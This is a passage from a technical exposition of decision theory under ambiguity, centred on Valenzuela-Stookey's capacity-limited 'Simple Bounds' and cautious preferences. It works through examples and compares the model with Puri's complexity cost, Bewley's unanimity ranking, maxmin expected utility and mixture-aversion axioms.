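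L(f) = max Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · (lowest payoff of f on Tᵢ),

where the maximum runs over ways of cutting the sorted payoffs into at most N cells T₁, T₂ and so on. For the upper bound, one uses each cell's highest payoff and looks for the minimum. Valenzuela-Stookey names this the "Lebesgue approach", after the integral that divides up a function's values instead of its inputs. It implies that the bounds depend only on the probability of each payoff, so an act that pays on scattered states is no harder to bound than one that pays on ranges.

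For example, take an act with five equally likely payoffs of 0, 10, 40, 50 and 100 units of utility, and a person with capacity 3. There are six ways to cut the list into three cells:

| Cells | Value of the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 / 10 / 40, 50, 100 | 26 |
| 0 / 10, 40 / 50, 100 | 24 |
| 0 / 10, 40, 50 / 100 | 26 |
| 0, 10 / 40 / 50, 100 | 28 |
| 0, 10 / 40, 50 / 100 | 36 |
| 0, 10, 40 / 50 / 100 | 30 |

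Merging the payoffs that are close together gives the best lower bound, 36, and the best upper bound, 44. The expected utility is 40.

Listing every possibility soon becomes slow, since there are nearly four million ways to cut the 101 payoffs of the bet on red into five cells. Valenzuela-Stookey points out that one can instead find the maximum-weight path through a network. The network has a point before each payoff in the sorted list and one after the last. An arrow from one point to a later one represents a cell that holds all the payoffs between them, and the arrow's weight is the cell's probability times its lowest payoff. Each path from the first point to the last with at most N arrows is a way of cutting the list, and its total weight is the value of the resulting lower bound. In the example with five payoffs, the best path has arrows of weight 0, 16 and 20.

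One finds the best path by working out the best way to reach each point with one arrow, then two, and so on, using the previous results each time. For the bet on red and a capacity of 5, this takes about 26,000 steps.

Each extra unit of capacity raises the lower bound by less than the one before. In the example where the act pays the state, going from capacity 2 to 3 raises the bound by 1/12, going from 3 to 4 raises it by 1/24, and going from 4 to 5 raises it by 1/40. In general, cutting a cell at the payoff c moves its states at or above c up from the cell's lowest payoff a to c, so the gain is (c − a) times their probability. The gain from a given cut is larger in a wider cell, because a is lower and more states lie above c. This property is called submodularity. Earlier cuts narrow the cells and so reduce the gain from later ones. Tian (2022), in *Optimal Interval Division*, shows that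 submodularity implies decreasing returns in a broad class of problems about dividing an interval.

One can also read the lower bound as a pessimistic belief. With capacity 2, the lower bound of the act that pays ω in state ω has the value the act would have if ω were 0 or ½ with equal odds. Valenzuela-Stookey calls this distribution of ω the lower-perceived distribution. It moves the probability of each cell to the cell's worst point, so the act looks worse than it does under the prior. As the capacity grows, the lower and upper bounds both approach expected utility. For any finite capacity, the perceived distribution depends on the act, so it is not a fixed distorted prior.

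### When one outcome becomes two

Splitting one payoff into two slightly different ones can take an act beyond a person's capacity, but her choices barely change. Suppose that two acts never differ by more than a small amount ε of utility. Subtracting ε from each value of the first act's lower bound gives an act that has no more values than before and lies below the second act. The second act's lower bound is therefore worth at least as much as the first's minus ε. The same argument works in the other direction and for upper bounds, so neither bound can move by more than ε.

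In the Simplicity Representation, a model of choice between lotteries with known odds by the economist Indira Puri, an extra outcome has a fixed cost. The value of a lottery p is

V(p) = Σₓ p(x) · u(x) − C(n),

where n is the number of outcomes and C is increasing. Puri (2025), in *Simplicity and Risk*, axiomatises the model and tests it experimentally. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses Puri's S-shaped formula for C, in which the cost rises slowly at first, most steeply around a particular number of outcomes, and then levels off.

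For example, suppose a lottery pays 30 dollars with probability 0.4 and 20 dollars with probability 0.6. In Puri's model, with utility linear in money, splitting the 20-dollar prize into two equally likely prizes of 20 − ε and 20 + ε lowers the lottery's value by C(3) − C(2), however small ε is. Under the Simple Bounds approach, if the prizes depend on uncertain events with the same probabilities and the person has capacity 2, the two acts bounding the split prospect are worth 24 − 0.6ε and 24 + 0.6ε. At ε = 0.01, she can place the prospect's value within a cent of the original 24 dollars.

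B. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger (2020) reported an experiment with this split, using stated odds and values of ε from 50 cents to 3 dollars. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) uses it to illustrate the fixed cost. The average certainty equivalent fell by 47 cents (standard error 11 cents) when ε rose from 0 to 50 cents, and then levelled off. The curvature of utility accounts for less than one cent of the fall. The certainty equivalent barely changed when the experimenters presented the original lottery as three events, two of them with the same 20-dollar prize, so the fall came from the number of distinct prizes rather than the number of events.

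A fixed cost fits these results better than bounds do. Someone with capacity 2 who valued the split prospect at its lower bound would lose 30 cents at the smallest split and 1.80 dollars at the largest, and someone with a higher capacity would lose nothing. Neither pattern levels off. The experiment does not directly test Valenzuela-Stookey's model, because lotteries with stated odds are constant acts in his framework and pose no difficulty, but he suggests that the same techniques could be applied to them.

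Puri's model also predicts that people will sometimes choose a simpler lottery over one that is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose that a third outcome lowers a lottery's value by 47 cents. Replacing half of the 60 percent chance of 20 dollars with a chance of 20.10 dollars adds only 3 cents to the average payoff, so a person prefers the original lottery. Monotonicity rules out the corresponding choice between acts. Valenzuela-Stookey regards this as a strength of his model, but Puri's participants did violate dominance, and did so more often as the lotteries became more complex.

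The two approaches also differ when a shared prize changes. Suppose prospect A pays 0, 10 or x with equal chances, and prospect B pays x with probability ⅓ and 4 otherwise. In Puri's model, x adds the same amount to the value of both, so it cannot affect which is better as long as it differs from the other prizes. Dong and Mononen call this property branch cancellation, and it is central to the axioms for the fixed cost that they offer as an alternative to Puri's. They also give a counterexample to her characterisation theorem, showing that her stated axioms allow preferences that the formula cannot represent.

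Branch cancellation fails for a person with capacity 2 who uses lower bounds. At x = 11, she merges 10 and 11, so A is worth 6.67 and B is worth 6.33. At x = 30, she merges 0 and 10, so A is worth 10 and B is worth 12.67. Her preference reverses because the payoffs determine which outcomes she can merge with the least loss of value. An experimenter could test this prediction by varying only x.

Valenzuela-Stookey contrasts his model with those that subtract a penalty for complexity, but such a penalty need not cause a jump. Principi, for example, subtracts a multiple of his distance-based measure of complexity. For the lottery above, the measure is 4 dollars, and the split raises it to 4 + 0.2ε, so the penalty changes smoothly. Puri's model has a jump because it counts outcomes.

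### Why the gaps are not Bewley's

A person may also be unable to rank an act against a range of constants under Truman Bewley's unanimity ranking. For a single act, the two models can leave exactly the same constants unranked. For the act whose payoff equals the state, for example, a set of priors under which the average state lies between ¼ and ¾ does this to the same constants as a capacity of 2. But Bewley's ranking satisfies Independence, so mixing two acts with a third never affects whether a person can compare them.

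Valenzuela-Stookey gives an example in which it should. Let f pay 0 if ω is below ½ and 1 if it is above, let g do the opposite, and let h pay 10ω². If a person with Bewley's preferences can rank f and g, she can also rank the even mixture of f and h against the even mixture of g and h. But f and g are simple bets, while each mixture takes a continuum of values over a much wider range.

Suppose that ω is uniform and a person has capacity 2. She finds f and g equally good, since each is worth ½. The mixture of f and h has a lower bound worth about 0.92 and an upper bound worth about 3.38. The mixture of g and h has bounds worth about 1.09 and 3.08. She cannot rank the mixtures, because each is better than the other on half of the states and neither has a lower bound worth as much as the other's upper bound. A larger capacity would not help unless it were infinite, because both mixtures have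 an expected utility of about 1.92, and for any finite capacity the lower bounds are worth less than that and the upper bounds more.

Mixing can also make acts comparable again. If she mixes each of these complicated acts evenly with an act that pays 5 − 5ω², the curved part cancels. Each mixture then takes only two values and is worth 2.625, so she is indifferent between the two mixtures.

The models also differ on simple bets. If a person with Bewley's preferences cannot price the act that pays the state, her priors must assign different probabilities to some event, so she cannot price a bet on that event either. Under C0, a person can price every bet on an event.

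Bewley's ranking seems more sensible in some cases. Suppose one act pays ω, and another pays ω − 0.1, except that it pays ω + 0.01 when ω is below 0.001. Almost anyone would choose the first. A person with Bewley's preferences compares the acts state by state and averages the difference, so she also chooses the first unless one of her priors gives the event that ω is below 0.001 a probability above 10/11. Under Uniform Comparability, she must bound each act separately. Because of the exception, the first act does not dominate the second, and she cannot rank the two until her capacity exceeds 10.

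## How caution is added to understanding, and whether the two can be told apart

A person with capacity 2 cannot rank the act that pays ω in state ω against a sure payoff of 0.4, but she still has to choose if somebody offers her the two. Valenzuela-Stookey predicts her choice with a second, complete ranking that fills the gaps in her Simple Bounds preferences. He takes the method from Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), who developed it for sets of priors in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*.

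### Two rankings for one person

Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. In their comparison to logic, the objective ranking, written ≿, contains the preferences that one can prove from agreed facts and accepted rules such as transitivity, while the subjective ranking, written ≿′, only has to be free of contradictions. The objective ranking may have gaps, because sometimes there is no proof either way, but the subjective ranking has none, because she eventually has to choose.

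Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires that she never reverse a preference she can justify:

if f ≿ g, then f ≿′ g.

Caution covers comparisons between an act f and a constant act c:

if f ≿ c does not hold, then c ≿′ f.

In other words, she goes for the sure thing unless she has a compelling reason to think the uncertain act at least as good.

Gilboa and colleagues apply these axioms to a person whose objective ranking is Truman Bewley's unanimity rule and whose subjective ranking satisfies certainty-independence. Under Consistency alone, the set of priors that explains her subjective ranking is contained in the set that explains her objective ranking. Adding Caution makes the two sets equal, so her subjective ranking follows maxmin expected utility. Suppose again that her priors put the average proportion of red balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Consistency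 then implies that the bet on red is worth at least 0.4 to her, the lowest expected utility across her priors, and Caution implies that it is worth no more than that.

The reasoning does not depend on priors. Caution gives an act the value of the best constant act that it objectively beats, whatever the objective ranking.

### Theorem 4 and its proof

Valenzuela-Stookey keeps both axioms and uses Simple Bounds preferences as the objective ranking. He adds a third axiom, Strong Consistency for Simple Acts, under which the two rankings agree completely on well-understood acts:

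for well-understood f and g, f ≿ g if and only if f ≿′ g.

Without it, a person who was indifferent between all acts would satisfy Consistency and Caution.

Theorem 4 states that the objective ranking satisfies the axioms of Theorem 3, the subjective ranking satisfies Archimedean Continuity, and the pair satisfies the three connecting axioms exactly when a single capacity N, prior P and utility function u represent both. The objective ranking is then a Simple Bounds preference, and the subjective ranking is

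f ≿′ g if and only if L(f) ≥ L(g),

where L(f) is again the expected utility of f's simple lower bound. These are cautious preferences.

One example shows every step of the proof. Suppose f pays ω, where ω is uniform between 0 and 1, and the capacity is 2. Then L(f) = ¼.

1. The act f is objectively at least as good as its simple lower bound. By Consistency it is also subjectively at least as good, so she values f at ¼ or more.
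2. Take any constant above ¼, such as 0.26. Since f does not objectively beat it, Caution makes the constant subjectively at least as good as f.
3. Step 2 holds for 0.251, 0.2501 and so on. By continuity it also holds at the limit, so she values f at ¼ or less.

So she is indifferent between f and a sure ¼. The same argument applies to every complicated act, and Strong Consistency for Simple Acts covers the simple ones.

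The last step, from these values to a ranking of all acts, also needs the subjective ranking to be transitive, a condition the theorem does not list. Valenzuela-Stookey notes that the subjective ranking inherits the other basic conditions on well-understood acts, but that does not determine how the decision maker ranks two complicated ones. Suppose she counts f as at least as good as g whenever L(f) is at least L(g) minus a margin, where the margin is the smaller of the two acts' gaps between lower and upper bound. The margin is zero if either act is well understood, so this ranking satisfies every condition the theorem lists. Yet with capacity 2 she would be indifferent between the act that pays ω and the act that pays ω − 0.1, while valuing them at 0.25 and 0.15. The step holds if transitivity is assumed, as Gilboa and colleagues do in their own theorem.

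With the complete ranking, she can also choose between two acts that her Simple Bounds preferences did not rank. The first pays ω. The second pays ω − 0.1 except in a few very bad states, where it pays slightly more than ω. With capacity 2, their lower bounds are worth 0.25 and about 0.15, so she takes the first act.

It is less clear that cautious choices are subjectively rational in the original sense. A person with capacity 2 can value each of the 100 two-valued bets that make up the bet on red from the unknown urn. If she thinks all compositions are equally likely, her values for these bets average 0.5, but she values their mixture at about 0.252. Someone could take her through the coin-toss argument for Independence and might well convince her that she is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues accept violations of Independence in the subjective ranking because a mixture can hedge, but these 100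 bets offer no hedge, since each does at least as well when there are more red balls. They also allow that someone who cannot reason in terms of mixtures may be subjectively rational while violating some of their axioms, and cautious preferences fit that person best. Her "objective" ranking contains only what she can work out on her own, which is less than what others could prove to her.

### Strict preferences and continuity

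Consistency lets the decision maker be subjectively indifferent between two acts even if one is objectively better. No ranking that satisfies Caution and continuity can also make every objective strict preference a subjective strict preference, though this stronger requirement would seem natural.

The act f that pays ω again shows why. With capacity 2, f is objectively at least as good as a sure ¼, but the reverse does not hold, because f's upper bound is worth ¾. So f is objectively strictly better, and the stronger requirement would make it subjectively strictly better too. But step 3 of the proof, which uses only Caution and continuity, implies that a sure ¼ is subjectively at least as good as f.

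Maxmin expected utility has the same difficulty. If the priors for the bet on red run from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet is better than a 40 percent chance of the same prize under some priors and worse under none. The bet is therefore objectively strictly better, but a maxmin decision maker is indifferent.

Theorem 4 keeps continuity and restricts the stronger requirement to well-understood acts. Valenzuela-Stookey also mentions a "lexicographic" alternative that keeps the requirement and drops continuity. It ranks two acts by statewise dominance when one dominates the other, and by their lower bounds otherwise. Taken literally, this ranking is not transitive. It ranks f above f's simple lower bound, because f dominates it, but ties both with a sure ¼, which neither dominates. Ranking acts by their lower bounds first and breaking ties by expected utility avoids the problem. Apart from differences on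 null events, this preserves every strict objective preference. It differs from cautious preferences only where they are indifferent, so the two would be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Other ways to fill the gaps

Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as much more demanding than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to value an act by its worst case. Without Caution, but with everything else in Theorem 4, including transitivity and completeness, the decision maker's value for an act f can be anything from L(f) to U(f), because f is objectively preferred to its simple lower bound and its simple upper bound is objectively preferred to f.

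Valenzuela-Stookey's opposite of Caution is Abandon:

if c ≿ f does not hold, then f ≿′ c.

Replacing Caution with Abandon gives Reckless preferences, which value every act at U(f). Under Abandon, the decision maker takes the uncertain act unless she has a compelling reason to prefer the sure thing. He suggests that these preferences may describe people who favour "nebulous prospects with high potential". Such a person treats the act as if it were as good as her limited understanding allows, which is not quite the same as believing that good states are more likely than they are.

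A person could also settle between the bounds, valuing an act at

V(f) = a · L(f) + (1 − a) · U(f),

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. Cautious preferences have a = 1 and Reckless preferences have a = 0. Every such rule satisfies Consistency. If f dominates g, both of f's bounds are at least as high as g's, and if L(f) ≥ U(g), then V(f) ≥ L(f) ≥ U(g) ≥ V(g). Valenzuela-Stookey does not study this family or give axioms for it, but it is the natural counterpart of the α-maxmin rule.

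Expected utility is also a consistent completion, because f's expected utility always lies between its bounds. The table gives the value of the uniform act under each rule.

| Completion rule | Capacity 2 | Capacity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Weighted, a = 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reckless | 0.75 | 0.55 |

A person who completes her ranking by expected utility makes the same forced choices whatever her capacity, so nobody could learn her capacity from those choices.

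*Ambiguity Made Precise*, by Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), contains a forerunner of these rules. One of its examples gives weight 1 − β to an act's expected utility and weight β to the best two-valued act below it. At β = 1 this is exactly a cautious preference with capacity 2. Ghirardato and Marinacci use the example to illustrate a much broader class of preferences and do not connect it with complexity.

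Other theorists have studied compromises between rules for sets of priors. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalises the method of Gilboa and colleagues to a decision maker who considers several ways of completing her ranking, and shows how her attitude towards them affects the result. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, start from a person with several sets of priors whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. She can compare acts f and g by two opposite tests. Act f passes the first if it is at least as good as g under every prior in at least one set, and the second if every set contains at least one prior under which it is at least as good. If her preferences are complete and never lead her from one constant act to a worse one by way of an uncertain act, she must average the two comparisons. This gives some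 support to weighted rules in general but does not carry over directly to simple bounds, because Nakamura and Yanagita's axioms include Independence.

Bewley's inertia assumption settles choices between acts that the objective ranking leaves unranked, without completing the ranking. The decision maker keeps what she has unless an alternative is objectively better, so she compares the upper bound of what she holds with the lower bound of what is offered. With capacity 2, someone who owns the uniform act would not sell it for less than 0.75, and someone who does not own it would not pay more than 0.25. With capacity 10, the two prices are 0.55 and 0.45. The prices differ by 1/N, where N is the capacity. Inertia has no effect on well-understood acts, for which the buying and selling prices are the same.

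### Who is more ambiguity averse

Economists usually define risk aversion by comparison with a person who is neutral to risk. Ghirardato and Marinacci define ambiguity aversion in the same way. Person 2 is more ambiguity averse than person 1 if, for every constant act c and every act f,

- when person 1 finds c at least as good as f, so does person 2, and
- when person 1 strictly prefers c to f, so does person 2.

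A person is ambiguity averse if she is more ambiguity averse than some expected utility maximiser. This definition assumes that constant acts are the only acts everyone must regard as unambiguous, and that expected utility maximisers are the only people who are obviously neutral to ambiguity.

The comparison makes sense only for people with the same utility function. Suppose two expected utility maximisers both believe that a ball is equally likely to be red or black, and the first has utility x for x dollars while the second has utility √x. The second is more willing to take a sure sum instead of a bet on the colour, but only because she dislikes risk. Ghirardato and Marinacci therefore add the condition that the two people have the same attitude to risk. This condition is unnecessary in the Anscombe–Aumann framework, because constant acts there include lotteries, so two people who pass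 the comparison must rank all lotteries alike.

Cautious preferences are ambiguity averse under this definition. Suppose a cautious person and an expected utility maximiser have the same u and P. The simple lower bound of f is nowhere better than f, so L(f) is at most f's expected utility. If the expected utility maximiser finds c at least as good as f, then c's utility is at least f's expected utility, and so at least L(f). The cautious person therefore also finds c at least as good as f. The same argument works for strict preference.

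Ambiguity aversion also falls as capacity rises. Any act with at most N values also has at most N + 1 values, so a person with capacity N + 1 can choose her lower bound from a larger collection. Her L(f) is therefore at least as high as that of a person with capacity N and the same u and P. Whenever she prefers a constant act to f, the person with capacity N does too. Similarly, every other consistent completion of Simple Bounds preferences values each act f at L(f) or more, which is why Valenzuela-Stookey calls cautious preferences the most ambiguity averse completion.

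The comparison can rank two cautious people only if they share the same prior. If one would pay 0.3 for a bet on an event and the other would pay 0.4, they would pay 0.7 and 0.6 respectively for a bet against it. The first is more willing to bet against the event and the second is more willing to bet on it, so neither is more ambiguity averse than the other.

Ghirardato and Marinacci also define unambiguous events and acts. For an ambiguity averse person, an event is unambiguous if the utilities she assigns to a bet on it and a bet against it, each with a prize of utility 1, add up to 1. Every event is unambiguous for a cautious person. An act is unambiguous if she ranks it, and every other act with the same partition, against constant acts just as her expected utility counterpart would. For a cautious person, these are the acts with at most N non-null cells, which are her well-understood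 acts.

### The claim of separation

Valenzuela-Stookey argues that the two can be separated because the objective ranking determines u, P and N, while Caution or Abandon describes how the decision maker evaluates acts she does not fully understand. Replacing Caution with Abandon while keeping N at 2 raises her value for the uniform act from 0.25 to 0.75, which are the bottom and top of the same range. Raising N to 10 while keeping Caution narrows the range, but she still values the act at the bottom of it. In a maxmin model, the set of priors represents both her understanding and her caution.

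But the capacity N also changes ambiguity aversion as economists measure it. The ambiguity premium is an act's expected utility minus the value a person gives it. For the uniform act and a cautious person, the premium is 1/(2N), or 0.25 with capacity 2 and 0.05 with capacity 10. By Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition, the person with capacity 2 is more ambiguity averse, although both people follow the same completion rule for acts they do not understand. Ghirardato and Marinacci warn that their measure also picks up departures from expected utility that may have nothing to do with ambiguity, and they suggest "chance aversion" as another name for it. Valenzuela-Stookey's separation therefore holds only if "attitude" means the completion rule, and not if it means the premium, which is what experimenters usually observe.

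A single premium cannot reveal both N and the rule. With weight a on the lower bound, the premium on the uniform act is

½ − [a · (½ − 1/(2N)) + (1 − a) · (½ + 1/(2N))] = (2a − 1)/(2N).

Suppose she values the act at 0.4, so the premium is 0.1. She may be fully cautious with capacity 5, or she may have capacity 2 and a weight of only 0.7 on the lower bound. Raising the stakes does not distinguish these cases, because doubling every payoff doubles the premium whatever a and N are.

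Acts with fewer values help to tell caution and understanding apart. Suppose an act has n equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If n is at most N, she understands the act and the premium is zero. With four values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1) and capacity 3, merging one pair of neighbours puts the lower bound ¼ · ⅓ = 1/12 below the act's expected value and the upper bound 1/12 above it, so the premium is (2a − 1)/12. The table shows the premiums of four people who all have a premium of 0.1 on the uniform act.

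| Capacity and weight | 3 values | 4 values | 5 values | 6 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2, a = 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| N = 3, a = 0.8 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| N = 4, a = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| N = 5, a = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |

An experimenter could add values one at a time until a premium appeared. The last act without a premium gives N, and the size of the premium after that gives a.

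This fails if a is exactly ½, because the two bounds then cancel out on symmetric acts. An asymmetric act would still show a difference. For example, an act that pays 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.25. With capacity 2, its bounds are worth 0.2 and 0.4, so a person with a = ½ values it at 0.3, above its expected utility.

All this assumes that she follows a weighted rule. Without that assumption, forced choices can only put an upper limit on her capacity. For example, she might choose exactly like a cautious person with capacity 5 but have an objective capacity of 2 and value each complicated act at its best five-valued lower bound. That rule satisfies Consistency because it respects dominance and always gives a value between her two-valued bounds. She would understand less than the cautious person and be less cautious about what she did not understand,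 but their forced choices would be identical.

To distinguish them, an experimenter needs evidence about the objective ranking. The experimenter could let people decline to rank two prospects, or give them one prospect and see what they would trade it for. Under inertia, a person with an objective capacity of 2 would sell the uniform act for no less than 0.75 and buy it for no more than 0.25. With an objective capacity of 5, the prices would be 0.6 and 0.4. The gap depends only on the objective capacity N, but other factors, such as a dislike of losses, also lead people to ask more for things they own, so the experimenter would have to check that the gap disappears for acts with two values.

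### Other attempts at separation

In *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) try to derive the objective part from forced choices alone. They count an act f as unambiguously better than an act g if f remains at least as good when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. A set of priors represents this relation, and they interpret the set as the ambiguity the person perceives. They then represent her attitude to ambiguity separately. For a maxmin decision maker, the method recovers her set of priors.

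The method gives an odd result for cautious preferences. Suppose there are three equally likely states and her capacity is 2. She values a bet that pays 1 in state 1 at exactly ⅓. Let h pay 0.1, 0 and 1 in the three states. Its best lower bound pays 0, 0 and 1, so the 0.1 in state 1 does not count towards her value for h. Mixing 1 percent of the bet with 99 percent of h adds nothing, because the payoff in state 1 still does not count. Mixing in 1 percent of a positive sure amount instead raises the value, however small the amount. So the bet is not unambiguously better than even the smallest positive sure amount. If h pays 0, 0.1 and 1 instead, the lower bound puts the weight of the first two states on state 1, and the bet counts for ⅔. The method therefore gives state 1 a range of probabilities from 0 to ⅔, even though she values bets on and against it as an expected utility maximiser would.

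With capacity 3, the range shrinks to exactly ⅓. So in their framework, a limited capacity looks like perceived ambiguity, while under the comparative definition of 1997 it counts as greater ambiguity aversion. Neither approach can describe a person who holds one prior but cannot apply it to complicated acts.

The smooth model's separation of belief, represented by the weights on the priors, from attitude, represented by φ, is also disputed. To identify the weights, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji assume that a person evaluates bets on which prior is correct by expected utility. Larry Epstein objected in 2010 that a person who dislikes ambiguity about the colour of a ball drawn from an urn has just as much reason to dislike it in a bet on the urn's composition. If she does, her choices violate the model's axioms, and the weights no longer measure belief alone. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji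 replied in 2012 that the model handles Epstein's thought experiments without difficulty and that the separation stands.

Epstein's objection also applies to cautious preferences, because axiom C0 requires an exact price for every bet on the urn's composition. If ambiguity makes a decision maker reluctant to bet that the urn holds more than 50 red balls, and equally reluctant to bet that it does not, no prior P can describe her, and the estimate of N has no basis. One cannot reply that the model accommodates this behaviour, because C0 rules it out.

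The 2008 model of Thibault Gajdos and his co-authors avoids this problem because the decision maker is told the set of possible probabilities. An experimenter could similarly study capacity by stating the probability of each state and varying only the number of distinct prizes. But the prospects would then be close to ordinary lotteries, which pose no difficulty in Valenzuela-Stookey's model.

In 2022, Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yves Le Yaouanq used the method of Gilboa and colleagues to separate belief from attitude in the α-maxmin model. They keep both of its rankings, representing the objective one by unanimity over a set of priors and the subjective one by α-maxmin over the same set. Together the two rankings determine α and the set uniquely, which forced choices alone do not. The same approach would work for weighted simple bounds. The objective ranking gives L(f) and U(f), and one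 forced choice then gives a = (U(f) − V(f)) / (U(f) − L(f)). For the uniform act with capacity 2 and a value of 0.4, this is (0.75 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.7. The approach works only if the objective ranking can be observed.

Behavioural researchers have tried to measure beliefs directly instead. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* (2025) reports two experiments with 53 and 298 participants. Participants drew samples to learn which outcomes went with which colours, then chose, for real rewards, between options that differed in ambiguity. In both experiments, a recursive model that represents beliefs and preferences separately fitted better than maxmin expected utility. Participants whose inferred beliefs were more spread out avoided ambiguous options more often. The spread of beliefs also better explained differences between age groups, which had looked like differences in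 taste.

These results support the general idea that much of what looks like aversion reflects what people know. They do not favour N over other accounts of limited knowledge, because neither model compared limits the number of outcomes a person can handle. A cautious person also has a single prior that she cannot fully use, rather than a spread of beliefs. Testing for a capacity in this design would require changing the number of distinct outcomes behind a colour while keeping the spread of people's beliefs the same.

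## How cautious preferences differ from maxmin and other multiple-prior models

Using Caution to complete Truman Bewley's unanimity ranking gives maxmin expected utility, while using it to complete Simple Bounds preferences gives cautious preferences. The two complete rankings differ in how they rank mixtures because Bewley's ranking satisfies Independence and Simple Bounds preferences do not.

### A mixture that helps and a mixture that hurts

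Suppose again that ω is uniform between 0 and 1 and a person has capacity 2. One act pays ω and another pays 1 − ω. Each has a simple lower bound that pays ½ on half the states and 0 on the other half, so each is worth ¼. Their even mixture pays ½ in every state and is worth ½. A cautious person therefore values this hedge, as a maxmin person would. The mixture is the continuous version of mixing the bets on red and black from Ellsberg's unknown urn.

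Let f pay 0 if ω is below ½ and 1 otherwise, and let g pay 0 if ω is below ¾ and 2 otherwise. She understands both acts and values each at ½. Their even mixture pays 0 if ω is below ½, ½ if ω is between ½ and ¾, and 3/2 if ω is higher. Because the mixture has three values, she has to bound it from below. A bound that pays ½ once ω reaches ½ is worth ½ · ½ = ¼, and one that pays 3/2 once ω reaches ¾ is worth ¼ · 3/2 = 3/8. She values the mixture at 3/8, less than the ½ she assigns to f and to g.

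Uncertainty Aversion and every maxmin model rule out valuing f and g at ½ each but a mixture of them at less than ½. If a maxmin person values both at ½, each has an expected utility of at least ½ under every prior in her set. The mixture then does too, so she values it at ½ or more.

Capacity 3 would remove the loss in this example, but not in general. If two acts each divide the states into N ranges at different cut-offs, their mixture can have up to 2N − 1 values.

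A cautious person never gains from mixing two equally good acts that she understands, because the mixture has the same expected utility as the two acts and its lower bound cannot be worth more than that. So she gains from hedging only when at least one of the acts is too complicated for her. An experimenter could test this with two bets on the composition of Ellsberg's urn, one that it holds at least 50 red balls and one that it holds fewer. A maxmin person whose priors put the probability of the first event from 0.4 to 0.6 values each bet at 0.4 and the even mixture at 0.5. A cautious person who thinks all compositions equally likely values the bets at about 0.505 and 0.495 and gains nothing from mixing them.

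### Comonotonic Mixture Aversion

The acts f and g above are comonotonic, meaning that they never rank a pair of states in opposite orders. Both pay at least as much when ω is higher. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that cautious preferences always satisfy Comonotonic Mixture Aversion:

if f and g are comonotonic and f ~ g, then f ≿ αf + (1 − α)g for every α between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that L(f) is the largest value of Σ P(T) · (lowest payoff of f on T) over all partitions with at most N cells T.

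1. In any cell, some state is the worst one for both acts. To find it, take the states where f is lowest and, among those, one where g is lowest. If g were lower still in some other state of the cell, f could not be higher there, because the acts are comonotonic. That state would then have been the choice.
2. The lowest payoff of the mixture on the cell is therefore α times f's lowest payoff plus 1 − α times g's.
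3. Adding up over the cells of any one partition, the mixture's bound is worth α times f's bound plus 1 − α times g's bound on that same partition.
4. Neither bound can be worth more than L(f), which equals L(g). So no partition gives the mixture more than L(f).

She strictly dislikes the mixture unless a single partition is best for both acts. In the example, f needs a cut at ½ and g needs one at ¾, but she can make only one.

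Without comonotonicity, the second step becomes an inequality. The lowest payoff of the mixture on a cell can exceed the average of the two acts' lowest payoffs, because one act may do well where the other does badly. This smoothing within cells raises the value of a mixture, while a difference between the acts' best partitions lowers it. The acts that pay ω and 1 − ω share a best partition, with a cut at ½, so only the smoothing affects the value of their mixture. More generally, a cautious person satisfies Uncertainty Aversion for any two equally good acts that share a best partition.

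Valenzuela-Stookey reports from work in progress that, within a broad class of preferences satisfying Comonotonic Mixture Aversion, cautious preferences are the most ambiguity averse and the most averse to mixtures of N-simple acts.

The aversion depends on when the randomisation takes place. If a coin toss decides between f and g before she evaluates anything, she faces one of two acts worth ½ each. She loses 1/8 only if she combines the coin toss and the acts into a single three-valued act and tries to value that. The Anscombe–Aumann framework treats the two procedures as the same. Oechssler and Roomets point out that the framework matters for the standard models too, because ambiguity-averse maxmin and Choquet preferences imply a strict taste for randomisation within it. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) reverse the order so that the randomising device resolves first, and in their model ambiguity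 aversion appears as a dislike of certain randomisations between unambiguous acts. Cautious preferences also lead to a dislike of randomising between acts that are unambiguous on their own, but they keep the usual order.

### N-Ambiguity Aversion

Part of Uncertainty Aversion survives. Hartmann and Kauffeldt studied a weaker axiom in 2019, N-Ambiguity Aversion, which applies only when the mixture itself is N-simple:

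if f₁, …, fₙ are all equally good and some mixture f of them takes at most N values, then f ≿ f₁.

Under cautious preferences with capacity N, a well-understood mixture of equally valued acts f₁ to fₙ is worth at least as much as each of those acts. Because the mixture is well understood, its value is its expected utility, which is the weighted average of the expected utilities of f₁ to fₙ. None of these is below the common value L(f₁), so their average isn't either.

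The preference for mixing two bets can be strict even when there is almost nothing to hedge. In an example from *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025), an urn contains red, green, blue and black balls in unknown proportions. One bet pays 105 dollars on red and 95 on green, and another pays 95 on red and 105 on green. Nakamura and Yanagita use these bets to question Uncertainty Aversion, because it is unclear that randomising between them resolves any uncertainty.

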